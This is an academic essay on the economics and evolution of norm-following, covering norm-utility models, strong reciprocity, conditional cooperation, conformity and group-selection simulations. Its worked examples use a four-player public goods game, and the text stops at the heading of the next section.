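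People can accept a rule without following it for its own sake. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains that people who accept a rule intend to conform to it, criticise those who don't, and regard such criticism as legitimate. They can have any reason for this attitude, including tradition, a wish to do as others do, or long-term self-interest. Judges, for example, might apply the law simply to collect their pay. A player who upholds the group's rule because a collapse would cost 12 tokens a round could therefore take the internal point of view. Hart gives good reason to think that fear of punishment isn't the only motive for obeying rules, but his argument doesn't show whether people would obey if they had nothing to gain.

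### Commitment

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) describes a motive that excludes gain, which he calls commitment. On his first definition, a person acts from commitment when they choose something they believe will leave them worse off than another available option. Sen separates commitment from sympathy, in which other people's welfare affects one's own, as when news of torture makes somebody sick.

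That definition leaves out people who do the right thing and happen to benefit. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) explains that Sen therefore widened it to include acts that are also best for the agent, provided the agent didn't choose them for that reason. Such an act qualifies if the agent would still have chosen it when they expected to do better by choosing another. Peacock concludes that whether an act counts as commitment depends on the agent's reason for it, not on its effect on their welfare.

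Sympathy can produce cooperation without any norm. In the four-player game, contributing a token costs its owner 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 between them. Someone who values another player's token at more than half a token of their own will therefore contribute. The useless ceremony in the repeated game distinguishes sympathy from norm-following. Attending costs 5 tokens and helps nobody, so a purely sympathetic player who faces no penalty stays away, while a player committed to the group's rules may go.

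Rules like those in *Social Norms* (Elster, 2012) would produce such attendance. Rational action has the form "If you want to achieve Y, do X", but the simplest norms have the form "Do X" or "Don't do X", and so are "not outcome-oriented". Other norms are conditional. One of Elster's examples is to do X if others do Y, and another is to do X if it would be good if everyone did. A player who follows the second contributes even when nobody else does, and ends the round with 8 tokens while the others have 28 each. This rule depends partly on outcomes, but the player doesn't consider what their own contribution will achieve.

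### The norm-utility model

Economists usually represent the motive as a cost that an agent bears for breaking a norm. In the standard model, an agent maximises

u = m − k × d

where m is the agent's material payoff, d is how far the agent departs from the norm, and k is the weight the agent gives to that departure. If the norm is to contribute everything, d is the number of tokens withheld. Contributing one more token lowers m by 0.6 and lowers d by 1, so it changes utility by k − 0.6.

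A player with k above 0.6 therefore contributes all 20 tokens, even in the last round and even in secret. If k is 0.7, withholding everything gains the player 12 tokens, but breaking the norm lowers utility by 14. If k is 0.5, the gain is still 12 but the loss is only 10, so the player contributes nothing. In this simple form, the model predicts that people contribute everything or nothing. To explain someone who contributes half, each additional token withheld must lower utility by more than the one before.

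The weight on the norm adds to the effect of sanctions. A single punisher takes 6 tokens from a player who withholds all 20, or 0.3 per token withheld. That isn't enough to deter a selfish player, but it deters anyone with k above 0.3. Such a player would not count as committed under Sen's test, because they would defect if nobody punished, yet the norm is about half of their motive. Neither fear nor principle would have been enough alone, so there is no good answer to whether the player "really" acts from one or the other.

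The model also shows why a response to price isn't evidence against intrinsic norm-following. If the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.2 instead of 1.6, contributing a token would cost 0.7, and players with k between 0.6 and 0.7 would stop contributing. They would care about the norm as much as before, but the cost would now exceed their k.

The duty to punish needs a separate weight. If neglecting it feels worse to a player than losing 2 tokens, that player does not face the second-order problem, even in a single round with nobody watching.

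A group with only two punishers may still have a cooperation problem, because it takes three to deter a selfish defector. But two are enough if the defector gives the norm any weight at all.

### Strong reciprocity

Some economists and anthropologists think that many people give weight to both duties. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher wrote in 2003 that strong reciprocators reward others for cooperating and punish them for breaking norms even when they gain nothing from it. This reciprocity is stronger than that in the folk theorem, where players punish only because they expect to be better off later.

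*The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) defines strong reciprocity by comparing payoffs. Strong reciprocators obey a norm that benefits the group and punish its violators, although they earn less than selfish members, who do neither, and less than "pure cooperators", who obey but never punish. Pure cooperators are therefore second-order free riders, even if they never think about the cost of punishing.

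In the norm-utility model, a pure cooperator puts enough weight on contributing to do it, but too little on punishing to punish others. Bowles and Gintis point out that pure cooperators weaken cooperation when they replace reciprocators, because selfish members shirk more as the risk of punishment falls. A group made up only of pure cooperators would do as well as any other, but intrinsic motives to contribute are not enough to protect cooperation in a group that also has selfish members.

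As in the four-player game, punishers give up little once almost everyone cooperates. A weak motive can then sustain punishment, though a much stronger one may be necessary to establish it. Bowles and Gintis argue that the disposition to punish could have spread among early hunter-gatherers despite the disadvantage to those who had it.

Their reciprocators work whatever the rest of the group does and express disapproval only by excluding shirkers. The reciprocators Fehr and Fischbacher describe come closer to returning like for like. The difference matters because a person who contributes only when others do can be sincerely attached to the norm and still contribute nothing.

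### Following a norm if others do

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know of and prefer to follow if two conditions are met. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must believe that enough others think they ought to follow it. Some members must also expect a sanction. By this definition, a norm can exist in a group where nobody currently obeys it, because the members would obey if their expectations changed.

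In the norm-utility model, this means that k applies only when enough other players contribute. Suppose k is above 0.6 for all four players once their condition holds, and each decides based on what the others did in the previous round. The first player contributes regardless, the second if at least one other player did, the third if at least two others did, and the fourth if all three others did. The first player contributes alone in the first round, and one more player joins in each round until all four contribute.

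If someone who waits for one other contributor replaces the unconditional player, the thresholds become 1, 1, 2 and 3, and nobody contributes. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used similar examples in 1978 to show that two crowds with almost the same makeup can behave completely differently.

| Round | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Thresholds 1, 1, 2, 3 | Same, if a threshold-1 player contributes unprompted in round 1 | Same, if that player does so in rounds 1 and 2 |
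|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 contributor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A single generous act isn't enough to get everyone contributing in the group with the higher thresholds. If a threshold-1 player contributes once, the other threshold-1 player contributes in the next round, but by then the first player has seen nobody else contribute and has stopped. The two alternate contributions indefinitely. If the first player persists for one more round, both contribute together, the player with a threshold of 2 follows, and then everyone does.

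Once everybody contributes, each player sees three others contributing, which meets even the highest threshold, and cooperation recovers if any one or two players forget in the same round. The same group can therefore stay at either no cooperation or full cooperation. Low contributions don't show that people lack a motive to follow the norm, since they may be waiting for one another to contribute.

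Conditional preferences turn the game from a dilemma into a coordination problem, because each of these followers prefers to contribute if the others will. They need reassurance more than deterrence, which may explain the indirect effect of punishment that Shinada and Yamagishi found.

It is hard to say whether conditional followers follow the norm for its own sake. Their behaviour depends on what others do, which makes the motive look external. But contributing costs them 12 tokens however many others contribute, so their condition isn't about a benefit to themselves. When others contribute, a conditional follower gives up the 12 tokens, while a selfish player would keep them and still benefit from the others' contributions.

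The available tests give different results for a conditional follower. The Stanford encyclopedia's test is whether someone would still comply without rewards, punishments or social expectations, and a conditional follower would not. Sen's test is whether they would make the same choice if it wasn't best for their own welfare, and they might well do so. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter on voluntary obedience to law, uses a practical definition, compliance when nobody is monitoring. It also notes that psychologists usually reserve "intrinsic" for activities people find rewarding in themselves. Hardly anyone enjoys paying tax, so by that standard even people who pay it on principle would rarely qualify.

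When people follow a norm only if others follow it or expect them to, their reason for this condition matters more than the label we give their behavior. Some may think the norm binds them only while others do their share, so others' conduct helps determine what they owe. Others may care about what people expect because they fear disapproval, which is an ordinary sanction. An experimenter could separate these motives by letting players see what others contribute while keeping each player's own contribution anonymous. Players who fear disapproval would then stop contributing, and those who want to do their fair share would continue.

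### Whether people weigh norms at all

Some philosophers think the norm-utility model misdescribes obedience because it treats a norm as one more consideration to weigh against others. Joseph Raz argued that an authoritative rule gives people an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A chess player doesn't compare the costs and benefits of moving a bishop like a knight. On this view, someone who calculates whether obeying a rule is worth 12 tokens has already stopped treating the rule as an exclusionary reason.

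*Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) tested this view with 784 people recruited online. Each chose between option A, which paid them 6 tokens worth ten cents each, and option B, which paid them 5. One option also gave a second person 5 tokens and the other gave that person 1, and each was equally likely to be the one that gave 5. Before choosing, participants could find out which option gave 5, either for free or for one cent. Some saw a written request to choose A and some saw a request to choose B, but all could ignore it.

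Without a request, 32 per cent of participants looked up the other person's payoffs, compared with 25 per cent when there was a request, whether selfish or sacrificial. Hoeft and colleagues argue that people who weigh every consideration should have looked more often when they were asked to give up money, since the information might have given them a good reason to refuse.

The norm-utility model predicts this only for some people. Suppose participants value the recipient's tokens at half their own. A request to choose A makes the information irrelevant if disobeying feels worse than losing 1 token, because nothing a participant could learn would then justify choosing B. A request to choose B has the same effect only if disobeying feels worse than losing 3 tokens. The two requests should therefore produce different amounts of searching only among people for whom disobeying feels as bad as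 losing between 1 and 3 tokens. If most people care very little or a great deal about obeying, the model also predicts roughly equal searching.

The statistical evidence is modest too. The reduction from 32 to 25 per cent was barely significant (p = 0.04), Hoeft and colleagues hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, and they report a statistical power of only 0.52 for the comparison between the two requests. Better evidence for intrinsic norm-following comes from participants who looked and learned that A was better for both people. The request for B still made them about 18 percentage points less likely to choose A. Neither money nor sympathy gave them a reason to obey, though they may have wanted to please the experimenters.

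### The charge that the model is empty

The norm-utility model easily accommodates Hoeft and colleagues' result, which suggests a more serious objection. An economist can say that someone's k is above 0.6 if they contribute and below 0.6 if they don't. Because the model fits every possible choice, adding a taste for obedience redescribes the behaviour without explaining it.

Sen made this complaint about economics generally. If whatever a person chooses counts as what they prefer, a consistent egoist, altruist or class militant will always appear to maximise their own utility. Sen called this "a remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves "defined only by behavior". He was criticising people who defended self-interest by definition, but his criticism applies equally to those who defend norm-following in the same way.

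Sen also saw that such a theory can fail, because it requires choices to be consistent and observation can show that they aren't. In the four-player game, a person who contributes when a token costs 0.6 should also contribute when it costs 0.4, provided the norm and everything else stay the same. If they don't, the model is wrong about them. Sen warned that such tests are difficult in practice because people's tastes may change between choices, and an economist who wants to keep the model can always say that k has changed.

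A better reply is to measure the model's terms separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did this for the norm in 2013. They asked one group of people to judge how socially appropriate various actions were, and paid them for giving the same answer as most others. They used these ratings and the money at stake to predict how a second group would divide money. Because the ratings came from people who weren't making the decisions, Krupka and Weber couldn't adjust the norm to fit the choices.

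In 2016, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measured how much money people gave up to obey a pointless rule about waiting at traffic lights on a screen. People who gave up more also tended to cooperate more in later games with other people. Waiting at the lights helped nobody, so sympathy can't explain why people obeyed. The experiment could also have found no connection between obeying the rule and cooperating in the games.

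This is enough to answer the charge that the model is empty, but Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's task only ranks people by their willingness to follow a rule. It doesn't establish that a particular person has a k of 0.7 and will therefore contribute when a token costs 0.6. People might also obey in both settings because they want to do what the experimenters want. A more demanding test would measure k outside the laboratory and use it to predict a choice that the person believes no researcher will see.

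It is also doubtful that each person has a single k. In 2012 Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who gave up money to reject unfair offers weren't especially cooperative in other games. This suggests that the weights on contributing and punishing may be largely unrelated, contrary to the view that strong reciprocity is one disposition. If every norm needed its own weight, and researchers could learn that weight only by watching people follow that norm, the objection would regain most of its force.

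Economists disagree about whether these motives belong in a utility function. Sen wanted to distinguish several notions of preference, so that choosing something from commitment would not imply that it was best for the chooser. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) replied that economists should keep a single notion and analyse the many factors that determine it. The choice between these accounts matters little for predicting contributions. On either account, k is useful to the extent that we can explain what raises or lowers it, and the model takes k as given. Explaining why some people have a k above 0.6 and others don't requires knowing how they came to care about the norm, whether through learning, evolution or both.

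## The view that incentives produce lasting motives to obey

In a secret last round, a player with k above 0.6 gives up 12 tokens that a sensible knave would keep. On the third view, such players exist because caring about the norm benefited them or their group over the longer run, so evolution, learning or their own choice led them to obey without calculating.

An agent who calculates can do worse than one who follows the norm without calculating, because people calculate badly. In the four-player game, if the true chance of discovery is 80 per cent, defecting loses 2.4 tokens on average. A player who estimates the chance at 60 per cent will defect and do worse on average than one who never considered it. When defection really is safe from discovery, the player who calculates does better, so this argument works only if people underestimate the risk often enough.

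### Copying the majority

After rejecting the earlier solutions to the regress, Henrich and Boyd proposed one that depends on how people learn. People copy those who do well, and they copy what most others do. Copying is quicker than working out alone what to eat or how to fish, but people who carry the same habits into a public goods game may copy behaviour that lowers their own payoff.

In the model, each member of a group of N people decides once whether to contribute, and then several stages of punishment follow. At stage 1 people can punish defectors, at stage 2 they can punish those who failed to punish at stage 1, and so on. Anyone who means to contribute or punish forgets with probability e. People learn a separate habit for each stage, so someone might never punish defectors but still punish others for failing to punish defectors.

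After each game people revise their habits by copying. If p is the share of people with the cooperative habit at some stage, it changes by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)]

D is the payoff advantage of the cooperative habit, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly group members copy the majority relative to the successful. The last term favours whichever habit more than half the group has.

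Without punishment, contributing always earns less than defecting, and D is −1. Even when almost everyone contributes and p is close to 1, the bracket comes to −(1 − α) + α, which is positive only if α is above 0.5. Henrich and Boyd think real people are less conformist than that, because otherwise no useful invention could ever displace a common practice.

Much less conformity is enough to keep people punishing. When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, the only defections are mistakes, so a second-order free rider saves only the cost of punishing mistakes. Punishment at stage 1 then lasts if

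α > e × (cost of punishing ÷ cost of being punished), approximately.

With an error rate of 5 per cent, and 2 tokens spent to take away 6, the threshold is 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. This is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold for contributing without punishment. Group size drops out of the formula because the model measures a payoff difference relative to the most a person could lose, and both grow with the group.

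If people conform even less than this, a later stage may still hold, because the need to punish non-punishers arises only after two lapses instead of one. Each further stage requires one more lapse. In a group of four, the chance that at least one person forgets to contribute is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, so the threshold for stage 2 is about a fifth of the threshold for stage 1.

| Conformity needed, with 5% errors | Group of 4 | Group of 20 | Group of 100 |
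|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: punish defectors | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Stage 2: punish those who didn't punish at stage 1 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Stage 3: punish those who didn't punish at stage 2 | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Suppose α is 0.005 in a group of four. Conformity is then too weak on its own to keep people punishing defectors, but strong enough to keep them punishing anyone who fails to punish defectors. Failing to punish a defector therefore leaves a person worse off than punishing one, so people who copy the successful start punishing defectors too. Defectors then do worse than cooperators. Conformity is needed only to sustain the last stage, the punishment of non-punishers, because payoffs sustain the others.

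Henrich and Boyd conclude that any amount of conformity, however small, will stabilise cooperation at some finite stage. They assume that a group makes fewer than one error per stage on average, which at a 5 per cent error rate means fewer than 20 people. In their full equations, adding stages also lowers the threshold in larger groups, but very slowly. In a group of a hundred, somebody nearly always forgets, and halving the threshold would take more than a hundred further stages. Their conclusion therefore matters mainly for small groups. In large ones, the strength of conformity (α) must be close to 0.017, which is still small.

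Conformity can also make up for penalties that are too weak to deter anyone on their own. If the expected penalty is 90 per cent of what a defector saves, cooperation survives when α, the strength of conformity, is above about 0.09. If the expected penalty is half of what a defector saves, α must be above a third. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than they would from fear of the penalties alone, and why people vote.

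The model so far contains only habits, and Henrich and Boyd add motives through genes. Once cooperation is common, a person who seldom forgets to contribute or punish suffers fewer penalties, so natural selection can favour genes that make people like doing both. But where conformity makes up for weak penalties, people may gain more by forgetting than they lose in penalties, and genes for forgetting can spread instead. This can happen only if α is above a third, and they expect the real figure to be much lower.

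Universal defection is also stable in this model. Conformity keeps a group doing whatever it already does, so something else has to explain why so many groups ended up cooperating.

### Competition between groups

Darwin argued that tribes with many loyal and courageous members would defeat tribes with few. Biologists came to doubt this because migration soon makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, leaving few genetic differences for competition between them to select. Learned behaviour can remain different between groups despite migration if newcomers adopt local ways.

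Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson simulated competition between groups in 2003. *When in Rome, do as the Romans do* (Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn, 2007) extended the simulation and kept most of its settings. The paper's baseline has 128 groups of 64 people. Contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.2 units a year, punishing lowers it by up to 0.2, and a defector whom everyone punishes loses 0.8. People who mean to contribute fail 2 per cent of the time. Each year the groups pair off, and each pair fights with a probability of 1.5 per cent. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and the winners repopulate the losers' land.

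A defector saves 0.196 a year compared with a contributor, however rare defection is. If everyone tries to contribute, a contributor who doesn't punish saves only the cost of punishing mistakes (0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004). Competition between groups therefore has to offset a disadvantage of 0.004 to preserve punishment, but one of 0.196, nearly fifty times as large, to preserve contributions without punishment.

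Boyd and colleagues found that without punishment, cooperation lasted only in quite small groups. With punishment, it lasted in much larger ones, except when large group size was combined with frequent migration and rare wars. Guzmán and colleagues explain that large groups lose their punishers at about the same rate, so there is little difference between them for war to act on.

Guzmán and colleagues then let some agents copy whatever most of their group did, and let natural selection determine how common these conformists became. Cooperation reached a very high level and increased with group size. Conformists spread even though cooperation was the only problem the agents faced. Henrich and Boyd had suggested this but had not shown it. Each conformist who joined a group of punishers began to punish at once, so the groups stayed different from one another.

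War in these simulations gives each group an average 0.75 per cent chance of destruction a year, or about 17 per cent over 25 years. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from ethnographies of New Guinea that between 2 and 31 per cent of groups disappeared each generation. The simulated figure is within that range, but nobody knows how well it fits the conditions in which early humans lived.

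Groups can also compete without fighting, since people may move to a richer group or copy its customs, as *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out. Bowles and Gintis's model had no war. They began with 20 groups of 20 selfish agents, let a few reciprocators appear by mutation, and had reciprocators expel shirkers from the group. Reciprocators, selfish agents and agents who contributed but never punished ended up in roughly equal numbers. Successful groups still displaced unsuccessful ones, because a group that fell below six members disbanded and migrants from the largest groups took over its site.

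### How internalisation could evolve

The agents in these simulations punish or don't, and nothing in the model represents caring about a norm. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, modelled the caring itself. Each agent inherits a weight a and maximises

u = (1 − a)m + av

where m is the material payoff and v is the value that the group's norm places on the act. The weight starts near zero, so the first generations are practically indifferent to norms. It rose under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when the norm told people to punish free riders than when it only told them to contribute.

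In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) reran the model with 121 norms, each assigning a different pair of values to contributing and punishing. There were 500 groups of 16, and half of each group moved elsewhere every generation. When the value of punishing was high enough relative to that of contributing, the average weight settled between 0.2 and 0.4 and more than 80 per cent of agents contributed. Raising the value of contributing could reduce contributions. When it was at its maximum and the value of punishing was half of that, about 3 per cent of agents contributed.

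The four-player game suggests why. Suppose a player gives the norm a weight of 0.3. Punishing a defector costs 2 tokens, so the player does it if its value under the norm is at least 0.7 × 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 4.7 tokens. Contributing costs 12 tokens, so without a threat of punishment the player does it only if its value under the norm is at least 28. A modest attachment to norms is therefore enough to make some players punish, and their threats make everyone else contribute. If people follow a norm of contributing but not punishing, free riders can exploit them, and Kido and Takezawa think this is why the weight fails to evolve under such norms.

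Kido and Takezawa's cooperative groups contained a minority of "vigilantes", who had strongly internalised the duty to punish, and a majority who cared about payoffs and contributed to avoid the vigilantes. Gavrilets and Richerson also found a mixture, but usually most of their agents gave norms an intermediate weight, and only a few would sacrifice anything for a norm or ignored norms completely. If real groups resemble Kido and Takezawa's, most members contribute in response to incentives, which exist because some members have internalised norms. Such a group would typically include both people who stop contributing as soon as nobody is watching and people who pay to punish strangers.

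These simulations gave different results on conformity from the earlier ones. In Kido and Takezawa's model, a tendency to follow the majority didn't evolve from nothing. When they assumed that people already had the tendency from other parts of life, it helped cooperation to start, but punishment then usually took over and the tendency declined. Guzmán and colleagues had found that conformity and punishment thrived together. The difference may arise partly because their agents start life with their father's behaviour, while Kido and Takezawa's start with random behaviour. When Kido and Takezawa let children copy their parents, conformity became so strong that defection, once established, never gave way. These results can't settle what happened in human prehistory because they depend so heavily on how agents acquire their first behaviour.

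People can also come to value a norm within their own lifetime. *Modelling social norms* describes a model in which a person's view of what they ought to do moves a little after each round towards what they did, what their groupmates did and what an authority recommends. Suppose the threat of punishment makes a player contribute all 20 tokens although the player thinks nobody owes anything. If the player's view closes a tenth of the gap between belief and action each round, then by the seventh round the player believes that people should contribute more than 10, and a weaker threat would be enough to keep the player contributing all 20.

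This is the most direct route from sanctions to internalisation, but it depends on people adjusting their beliefs to match their actions, whatever made them act. It is doubtful that they do so when penalties are heavy. Someone who paid only because the fine for not paying was ruinous can already explain why they paid, and need not conclude that paying was right.

### Dispositions that others can see

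A motive to obey may also benefit the agent who has it without competition between groups, if others notice the motive. David Gauthier makes this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares a "straightforward maximiser", who cheats whenever it is advantageous, with a "constrained maximiser", who keeps to a fair arrangement with anyone expected to do the same.

Suppose two strangers meet once, and each can pay 2 tokens to give the other 6. If both help, each gains 4. If only one helps, the helper loses 2 and the other gains 6. If everyone could see each other's character, constrained maximisers would help each other and gain 4 each, while straightforward maximisers would gain nothing because nobody would help them. A selfish person who could choose a character would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

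Gauthier recognised that people are at best "translucent". Let r be the share of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. A constrained maximiser then earns 4rp − 2(1 − r)q on average, and a straightforward maximiser earns 6rq. Being constrained is better if

p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/2r.

Constrained agents must recognise each other at least twice as often as cheats fool them when half the population is constrained, and at least six times as often when a tenth is. The disposition is therefore hard to establish where most people lack it.

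Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit denied this, arguing that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. Their disagreement matters less for explaining cooperation than for deciding what people ought to do, because a person who has the disposition will help when the time comes, even if cheating would by then be safe.

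Few people choose their character the way Gauthier imagines. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions, rather than such a choice, give people a lasting motive to cooperate. A person who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody could find out. If guilt also shows in the face or voice, and is hard to fake, others can recognize such people and choose them as partners. In an experiment that Frank published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, people who had talked to strangers for half an hour predicted better than chance which of them would defect.

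Frank didn't expect honest people to take over completely, because checking a stranger's character takes effort. Suppose a check costs 1 token and is always accurate, and let r be the share of people who are honest. An honest person who helps everyone earns 6r − 2 on average, and one who checks first earns 4r − 1, so checking is worthwhile only when fewer than half of all people are honest. Cheats earn nothing while everyone checks, but they prosper once the honest share passes half and checking stops. The population therefore settles at about half honest people and half cheats, provided more than a quarter are honest at the start.

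The difficulty is that agents are rewarded for looking trustworthy, whether or not they are. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that motives are hard for others to see and that signs of them are reliable only if producing them takes some sacrifice. A cheat who learned to fake signs of honesty, such as blushing at the right moment, would do better than anyone else. Frank's argument works only if faking these signs is harder than being honest, which is plausible when people talk for half an hour and less so when they exchange a few messages.

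### Rules that allow no excuses

It is harder to judge who deserves a good reputation when people sometimes have good reasons not to cooperate. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two roommates who agree that each will clean when they can. One finds the kitchen dirty, and the other says work has been overwhelming, which may or may not be true. With a fixed rota, missing a day would break the agreement whatever the reason, so the first roommate wouldn't have to judge the excuse.

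In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Contributing normally costs 0.5 and benefits others by 0.75. One time in five, hardship raises the cost to 2, which makes contributing wasteful. Strangers then decide whom to trust. Being trusted is worth 2, and returning the favour costs 1. Under a rigid norm, strangers trust only contributors, while under a flexible norm they also trust anyone who seems to have had a good reason not to contribute.

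Suppose 30 per cent of false excuses succeed. Under the flexible norm, a person without hardship who fails to contribute loses a stranger's trust 70 per cent of the time. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the person's discount factor is at least 0.5 ÷ (0.7 × 2), or about 0.36. Under the rigid norm the loss is certain, and the threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. People whose discount factor lies between 0.25 and 0.36 will make up excuses under the flexible norm but contribute under the rigid one. But under the rigid norm, anyone with a discount factor above two thirds also contributes in hardship, giving up 2 to produce 0.75.

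Rigid norms can therefore survive among people too impatient for flexible ones. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect rigid norms among strangers and wherever excuses are easy to fake. They point out that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while women in early pregnancy, whose need may be as great, seldom do.

This may explain why so many norms have the form "Do X" without an exception for cases where X does more harm than good. It doesn't show that anyone follows such a norm for its own sake. The people in the model always consider whether obeying is worthwhile for them, though others judge them rigidly. Lie-Panis and colleagues don't model feelings of obligation, but they suggest that people may endorse strict rules because they sense that strictness keeps cooperation going. But somebody who never looks for excuses behaves just like the model's most patient people,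 who are the safest to trust. If others reward this behavior, a motive to obey without considering whether it is worthwhile could spread in the way Frank describes.

### Whether this is only incentives at an earlier time

Someone who thinks incentives are enough to explain cooperation could take all of this as support. If people care about norms because caring once benefited them, then incentives explain why they follow those norms.

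Incentives can produce a motive to obey that is not itself a desire for gain. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) follows the biologist Ernst Mayr in calling present motives proximate causes and the history behind them ultimate causes. Parents don't love their children in order to spread their genes, although that is probably why parental love exists. Similarly, a player who inherited honesty because it benefited their ancestors will contribute even in a secret last round, while a player who is honest only for gain will not. An artificial agent might also keep a habit its training rewarded, even after the rewards stop.

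The reply is partly right about the origins of these motives, but it depends on who gained from them. In Gauthier's and Frank's arguments, the honest person gains. In the simulation by Boyd and colleagues, punishers earn slightly less than neighbours who leave the punishing to them, and the trait survives because their group wins wars. No incentive ever made punishing the better choice for the punisher, so this version differs from the incentive view on both how the motive arose and how it works now.

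Other theories of cultural group selection depart from it much less. Smith's critical review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), separates theories in which people copy habits that harm them from theories in which punishment already puts obedience in people's own interest. In the latter, competition between groups only determines which of the folk theorem's many equilibria become common. Smith quotes Boyd's later statement that "norms maintained by self-interest will tend to be group beneficial". Groups of perfect knaves could compete in this way, so evidence that cooperative groups displace others doesn't by itself show that anyone has a lasting motive to obey.

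### What critics of group competition say

Smith accepts that larger and better organised groups have often displaced smaller ones, as farmers did hunter-gatherers. The evidence for conformity is weaker. The models assume that people copy the majority regardless of payoffs, but experiments on cooperation have seldom found this. In economic games where people can learn from one another, they tend to copy whoever earned the most, and since the top earners are usually the most selfish, cooperation falls.

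This counts less against Henrich and Boyd's model than it may seem, because the model already assumes that people mostly copy the successful and requires a weight of only about 0.017 on copying the majority. An experiment would need a great many participants to distinguish that weight from zero. But this also means the theory survives because its key quantity is too small to detect, which gives little reason to accept it. The simulations of Guzmán and colleagues are more vulnerable, because their conformists ignore payoffs entirely.

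Smith also questions how far norms govern behaviour. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. They are poor and their sons have trouble finding wives, so self-interest seems to guide these parents rather than the norm they profess.

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that the content of rules reflects who can enforce them. A rule may benefit the whole group because many members wanted it and could impose it, or benefit a few because those few were strong enough to impose it. This explains harmful and one-sided norms better than competition between groups does, since such competition should tend to remove them.

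Others deny that punishment needs group competition to evolve. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, changed three assumptions of the usual models. Their punishers could ignore some offences, free riders could respond to punishment by cooperating later, and each agent belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment then evolved because it benefited the punishers, even in fairly large groups. This result isn't surprising if punishment does reform people, since the punisher soon benefits from a reformed defector's cooperation.

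*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) provides some experimental support for a link between group competition and punishment. People punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish cooperators more. The increase came entirely from people matching their punishment more closely to what they expected from others. But the way people respond to a rival group today is weak evidence about whether such rivalry shaped human psychology in the past.

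These criticisms don't affect the arguments from visible character or from learning within a lifetime. The view that incentives leave lasting motives doesn't depend on group competition, though its best-known mathematical versions do.

### When the incentives disappear

How long a motive outlasts the incentives that formed it depends on where it is stored. In Henrich and Boyd's model, it lasts only as long as the punishment does. If everyone stopped punishing, the conformity needed to keep people contributing would rise from about 0.017 back to 0.5. Contributions would then decline as people copied the defectors, who would now be doing better.

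Cooperation can also erode while punishment is still available. Guzmán and colleagues describe an isolated group without wars or conformists, in which defecting is unprofitable as long as more than a quarter of the members punish. When someone occasionally defects, the punishers drive the defector out but end up slightly worse off than the members who left the punishing to them, so a few stop punishing. After enough such episodes, fewer than a quarter punish and defection takes over, though members would see no reason why a norm that had worked for years failed.

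An inherited capacity to care about norms should be far more durable. In a typical run of Kido and Takezawa's model, the capacity took more than a thousand generations to become common, which for humans would be about 30,000 years. Selection within groups steadily works against the capacity, but would presumably take a similar time to remove it. People would therefore keep the capacity through any change of government or law, though not necessarily their attachment to a particular norm.

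Learned attachments respond much faster, mainly to what other people do. Suppose the four players have all come to believe that they owe 20 tokens, and the group then abolishes punishment. If they all care enough to keep contributing, their beliefs match what they see and nothing changes. But if one player cares less and stops, each of the others sees an average contribution of 13.3 tokens from the other three. If their beliefs move a tenth of the way toward that average, after one round they think people owe about 19.3 tokens. The change is small, but it repeats every round and pushes the next least committed player closer to stopping.

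*Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) uses a fuller model of this kind and predicts that a group's long-run behaviour depends mostly on the balance between material payoffs and the values an authority promotes. Most learned motives would then be temporary, drifting towards whatever payoffs and authorities currently favour. Richerson and colleagues emphasise that this drift can be slow, because long participation in an institution shapes people's beliefs, skills and habits, and such deeply ingrained traditions emerge and decay slowly.

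Slow change also makes it hard to replace one set of motives with another by changing incentives. In *The right thing to do* (2017), a press report on the internalisation model, Gavrilets says the model can help explain why attempts to transfer institutions from one country to another often fail badly. An institution that works where people already feel bound to report a bribe may do little where they feel bound to protect a cousin who took one, even if the fines are the same.

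## Do people pay to punish, and do they punish those who do not?

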